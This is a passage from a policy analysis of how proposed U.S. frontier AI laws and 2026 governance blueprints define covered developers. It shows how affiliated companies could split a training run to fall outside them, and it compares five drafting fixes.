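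Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute covers "an individual or entity" that spent more than $1 billion on broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Legislators can follow spending more easily than training techniques, and a high threshold spares small firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan also see merit in a hybrid, in which training one model with 10^26 operations would bring the whole company under the law.

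Although they describe their target as companies or "closely related groups of entities", the sample has no affiliate clause. If L and C each spent $900 million, neither would meet the test, while their group spent $1.8 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan do anticipate this. They reply that courts and regulators already have ways to deal with such manoeuvres, and list four:

- veil piercing;
- substantive consolidation, in which a bankruptcy court pools the assets and debts of related companies;
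- the integrated-enterprise test from labour law;
- the common-control tests in bank regulation.

They add that so few companies are at the frontier that evasion in bad faith would be obvious.

Only part of this reply works. Veil piercing and substantive consolidation determine who pays a debt, so they can't make C a developer. The other two tests can bring a company within a law's scope, but bank regulators can apply common control because Congress wrote it into the statute, and the sample doesn't include it. The point about bad faith also doesn't cover a group that divided its research and its chips between companies years before the law existed. A drafter could easily fix this by borrowing "together with its affiliates" from the size tests in the FRONTIER Act. Ball and Ramakrishnan would presumably agree, because they offer the sample only as an illustration and conclude in favour of triggers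 based on entities "or related entities acting in concert".

They worry more about another objection, that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers that spend much less. They accept that entity-based regulation would then not be enough by itself, and suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. A version of this problem already exists. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, the model that L and C built cost about $167 million to train, a sixth of the sample threshold.

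### What the 2026 blueprints leave out

Three leading developers published plans for a federal law in June 2026: OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* and Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, also has a plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. None of the four plans mentions affiliates in its test of which developers to cover. The table applies each test to the companies in holding company H's group, one at a time.

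| Blueprint | Whom it covers | Result for H's group |
|---|---|---|
| ARI | Whoever trained or began a model of 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year | Probably L, which began the training and used about $110 million of computing |
| Anthropic | Developers of models above 10^25 operations with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending | Nobody, since L and C lack the money and the sales company P trained nothing |
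| OpenAI | No threshold of its own, but builds on the three state laws | The same gap as in those laws |
| Google | Companies that "have developed a frontier model", at first one of 10^26 operations | Probably L, C or both |

L only narrowly meets ARI's test. If L and C had each done half the training, each would have used about $83 million of computing, and neither would have met the spending condition. L would also fall outside the test if C supplied its chips for free. Anthropic's test has the opposite weakness, because L and C both easily pass its low compute threshold but P has the revenue.

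The blueprints still contain useful parts. ARI would count internal use as deployment and apply the main duties regardless of who uses a model or where, so L could not ignore how P's engineers use the model. Anthropic would require any third party with privileged access to a model, such as a version without its safeguards, to protect that model properly. Both want each developer to name an officer who is responsible for its safety framework. In a group, that officer would need authority over C as well as L. Anthropic also wants fines to rise with global revenue, which would have little effect on L unless the law counted its affiliates' revenue.

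Google proposes an industry-funded regulator under federal oversight, similar to the body that polices American stockbrokers. The proposal would replace the compute threshold with a test of what a model can do. The result of a capability test doesn't depend on how many companies trained the model, but it also doesn't determine which of them should join the regulator.

OpenAI wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, to evaluate the most capable models before release, but not to have the power to block them. It also wants Congress to pre-empt state laws on the same risks. If Congress copied the state definitions and pre-empted the state laws, the gap in how those definitions cover company groups would become national.

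### Five ways to draft a group rule

*Count the compute that all affiliates put into one model.* A short addition to the definition of a frontier developer would be enough:

> The computing power a person has used for a model includes all computing power that the person, its affiliates and anyone acting for their benefit used to train that model or an earlier version of it.

L and C would each have used 1.2×10^26 operations, and P's revenue would make both of them large developers. This approach needs no new agency and avoids regulating a graduate student who adjusts a downloaded model. Its main defect is that L and C would each have to publish a framework for the same model. It also doesn't cover distillation, unless the legislature adds the computing used to train any model that generated the training data.

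*Trigger the duties by the group's AI spending.* This is Ball and Ramakrishnan's test with the missing words:

> A covered developer is a person that trains general-purpose AI models and that, together with its affiliates, spent more than $1 billion developing such models in the previous calendar year, not counting payments between affiliates.

A group would no longer gain by splitting a training run, because the test doesn't depend on any particular run. But the test would not cover H's group unless the group spent six times what this model cost to train.

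Companies with no part in AI have their strongest complaint here. Suppose an insurer has a sister company that trains models. The insurer would have to sort its software budget into AI and everything else, and vouch for the result, even if it had never dealt with the lab. The U.S. House of Representatives text would add to this work, because its definition of AI spending isn't limited to general-purpose models. A narrower definition, like the one above, would let the insurer leave out the software that processes its claims. The law should also use the insurer's figures only to measure the group, and put duties only on companies that train or hold a model. Some accounting work would remain, but a group far below the threshold could use a rough estimate to show that it is.

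*Name one responsible company per group.* The law would let the group choose, within limits:

> If affiliates together train a frontier model, their ultimate parent must name one of them as the responsible company. That company must employ the people who direct the model's training and release, and must have written authority to obtain its affiliates' records and halt their work on the model. Until the parent names a company, the parent is responsible.

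These limits would stop H from naming C while L's researchers made the decisions. But if the clause began with "if a group includes a frontier developer", H could reply that its group includes none.

Investors may object to any rule that puts duties on a parent. An investor that took 51 percent of a struggling lab would become answerable for a model it doesn't understand. It might prefer to keep its stake below the rule's threshold and give up its board seats, which would leave the lab with less money and nobody to restrain it. Large technology companies that fund their own labs would be barely affected, so the rule could entrench them.

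The answer is to ask little of the parent. It would have to name the responsible company and make sure that company had the staff and money to do its job. A parent that did both would not be liable for the company's violations. A clear test of control, such as a majority of the votes or the right to choose most of the directors, would also help, because investors could tell in advance whether the rule applied. But such a test would miss a minority investor that directs a lab through contracts. The federal bill would already ease the change for the lab by giving it at least 90 days after it first becomes large to publish a framework.

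*Put duties on every affiliate that holds the weights.* Here the duties follow the model:

> A company that helped train a frontier model must protect any of the model's unpublished weights that it holds, record who can use them, and report critical safety incidents involving them. Each of its affiliates has the same duties.

It wouldn't matter whether L or C was the developer, since both helped to train a model that is above the threshold by any count. P would be covered as soon as it received a copy. However, nobody would have to assess whether the model was dangerous, so this design can only supplement the others.

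It would also cost more than a rule for one company. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology on OpenAI's plan, Khan (2026) warns that audits and evaluations could act as a "tollbooth" for start-ups entering the frontier tier. Separate security teams at L, C and P would add to the cost, but the law could let affiliates share one security programme. If the shared programme took ten people at $300,000 each, it would cost $3 million a year, or about 2 percent of what H's group spent on computing for this model. That is affordable now, but the percentage will grow as computing gets cheaper, which is a reason to review the threshold regularly.

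*Supervise the group and require reports of internal transfers.* This clause would start to apply well below the frontier:

> Once any member of a group has trained or received a model that took more than 10^25 operations to train, the ultimate parent must report the group's structure and its internal transfers of computing power, weights, data and staff. The regulator may inspect any member that supplied or received any of these.

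Only this design would give a regulator the facts needed to enforce the other four. ARI comes closest, proposing a standing team of examiners, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, and quarterly reports on how far developers have automated their own research. But its examiners would look at each developer, and ARI doesn't say whether they could extend an inquiry to an affiliate.

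Even if such reports were confidential, hackers or a foreign intelligence service might steal them. Google wants auditors to see only standard sets of documents, partly to prevent leaks. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that even a legal definition of dangerous algorithms could give away secrets. A regulator can reduce the risk by collecting totals and company names, not weights or training methods, and by having inspectors read anything more sensitive on the company's premises. The remaining risk is a good reason to keep the reports short.

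*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes a lighter alternative, which Hadfield first proposed in 2023 with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. Developers would register their most advanced models with the government before deploying them, and confidentially disclose each model's size, training data, test results and known risks. Commercial buyers would face penalties if they used an unregistered model, much as employers do if they fail to check that a new employee is legally allowed to work.

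Registration suits company groups well. P's business customers couldn't buy the model until someone had registered it, so H would have to decide who would do that. The government could also halt deployment by suspending the registration. Hadfield leaves open whether the check should apply when a business uses a model only internally, as P's engineers do.

### Three harder cases

H owns all its companies and they work on one model, which makes its group fairly easy to regulate. Other arrangements are harder:

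- A start-up trains a model with 8×10^25 operations, and engineers at its largest investor add 4×10^25. The investor has 30 percent of the shares but no votes, so it probably isn't an affiliate.
- A conglomerate that makes cement and sells insurance also owns a lab with 40 staff, whose largest model took 2×10^25 operations. The conglomerate spends $1.2 billion a year on AI, nearly all of it on factory robots and insurance claims.
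- L trains a model with 8×10^25 operations in California. A sister company in Singapore adds 4×10^25, keeps the finished weights there and sells access in Asia.

| Design | H's group | Start-up and investor | Lab in a conglomerate | Affiliate abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count affiliates' compute | Catches L and C, with duplicate filings | Catches the start-up | Leaves it out | Catches L |
| Group AI spending above $1 billion | Misses it at this level of spending | Misses the start-up, may catch the investor | Burdens it needlessly if all AI spending counts | Misses it at this level of spending |
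| One responsible company | Catches the company H names | Misses both, as they have no common parent | Leaves it out | Catches one company, which should be American |
| Duties on holders of weights | Catches each company with a copy | Catches both | Leaves it out | Catches the sister company, but only on paper |
| Supervision and transfer reports | Catches everyone involved | Catches the start-up, misses the investor's part | Burdens it needlessly | Reveals the transfer, but allows no inspection abroad |

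Counting compute works best overall. It covers the start-up because the words "anyone acting for their benefit" include the investor's engineers, even though the investor isn't an affiliate. But the investor's revenue wouldn't count, so the start-up would still be a small developer and owe only basic reports. A legislature that wanted to require more could treat companies that agree to build a model together as one developer, as Casper and colleagues suggest.

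The spending test does worst because it measures something only loosely related to the model. It can burden the conglomerate's lab while missing three projects that each produced a frontier model. (The EU would want to hear from the conglomerate's lab anyway, because its threshold is 10^25.)

The Singapore case shows the limits of national law. California can't send inspectors to a data centre in Singapore, and the sister company may be forbidden to hand over its records. In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court upheld California's conditions for pork sold in the state, although most of the farms are elsewhere. A rule about models trained and sold abroad would be harder to defend in court. If the duties were heavy, the group might also move L's part of the work to Singapore.

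A law can avoid some of this by putting the duty on the group member it can reach. L would have to report on the whole model, including the Singapore stage, and could send weights abroad only to an affiliate that had agreed to supply the information. Hadfield's registry would add pressure if the group wanted American customers, because registration would be a condition of selling to them. Neither measure would reach a group that trained and sold everything abroad. Governments would have to cooperate to cover such a group, and Google suggests agreements under which each country recognises the other's checks.

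The Atlantic Council wants to go much further and treat subsidiaries, resellers and investors together as the unit of regulation. Its proposal draws on its study of the spyware market from 1992 to 2024, which found that vendors set up subsidiaries abroad to get around export controls and other restrictions. The Israeli firm QuaDream, for example, reached European customers through a foreign subsidiary. The think tank would require companies throughout the chain of AI resellers and business customers to disclose their real owners, and would track executives who reappear at new companies.

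This makes sense for deciding who may buy access to a powerful model, which is the think tank's concern. It is too broad for deciding who must make a model safe. A reseller can identify its customers but can't test a model for dangerous capabilities, and a passive investor can do neither.

### Whether the gap is only theoretical

Some readers will think these changes unnecessary. Khan counts roughly five frontier labs, and Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American firms at five to ten. Officials know these companies by name, their largest models are far above the threshold, and no company is known to have divided a training run to avoid a law. Reopening three state laws would also give lobbyists a chance to weaken other clauses, and new wording can create gaps.

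For today's leading labs, this is mostly right. But an official who knows that H's group has trained a powerful model still can't demand a framework if no company in the group meets the definition. The Federal Reserve knew which companies owned nonbank banks and still lost in the Supreme Court. The number of companies will probably also grow as more models pass the threshold, and many of the new ones will be far less familiar than OpenAI or Google.

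The spyware cases show that companies will use subsidiaries to get around a rule that stops them from selling to their customers. They are weaker evidence that companies would do the same to avoid the state AI laws, which mainly require developers to publish and report information. A group has less reason to restructure to avoid those requirements, though it would have more reason if Congress passed the federal bill, which has heavier duties and fines.

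A legislature can justify the compute clause without evidence of evasion, because the clause is one sentence long and places no burden on a company that trains its models alone. The clause naming a responsible company adds only a little burden. Placing permanent examiners in every AI group would need a much stronger reason than anything that has happened so far.
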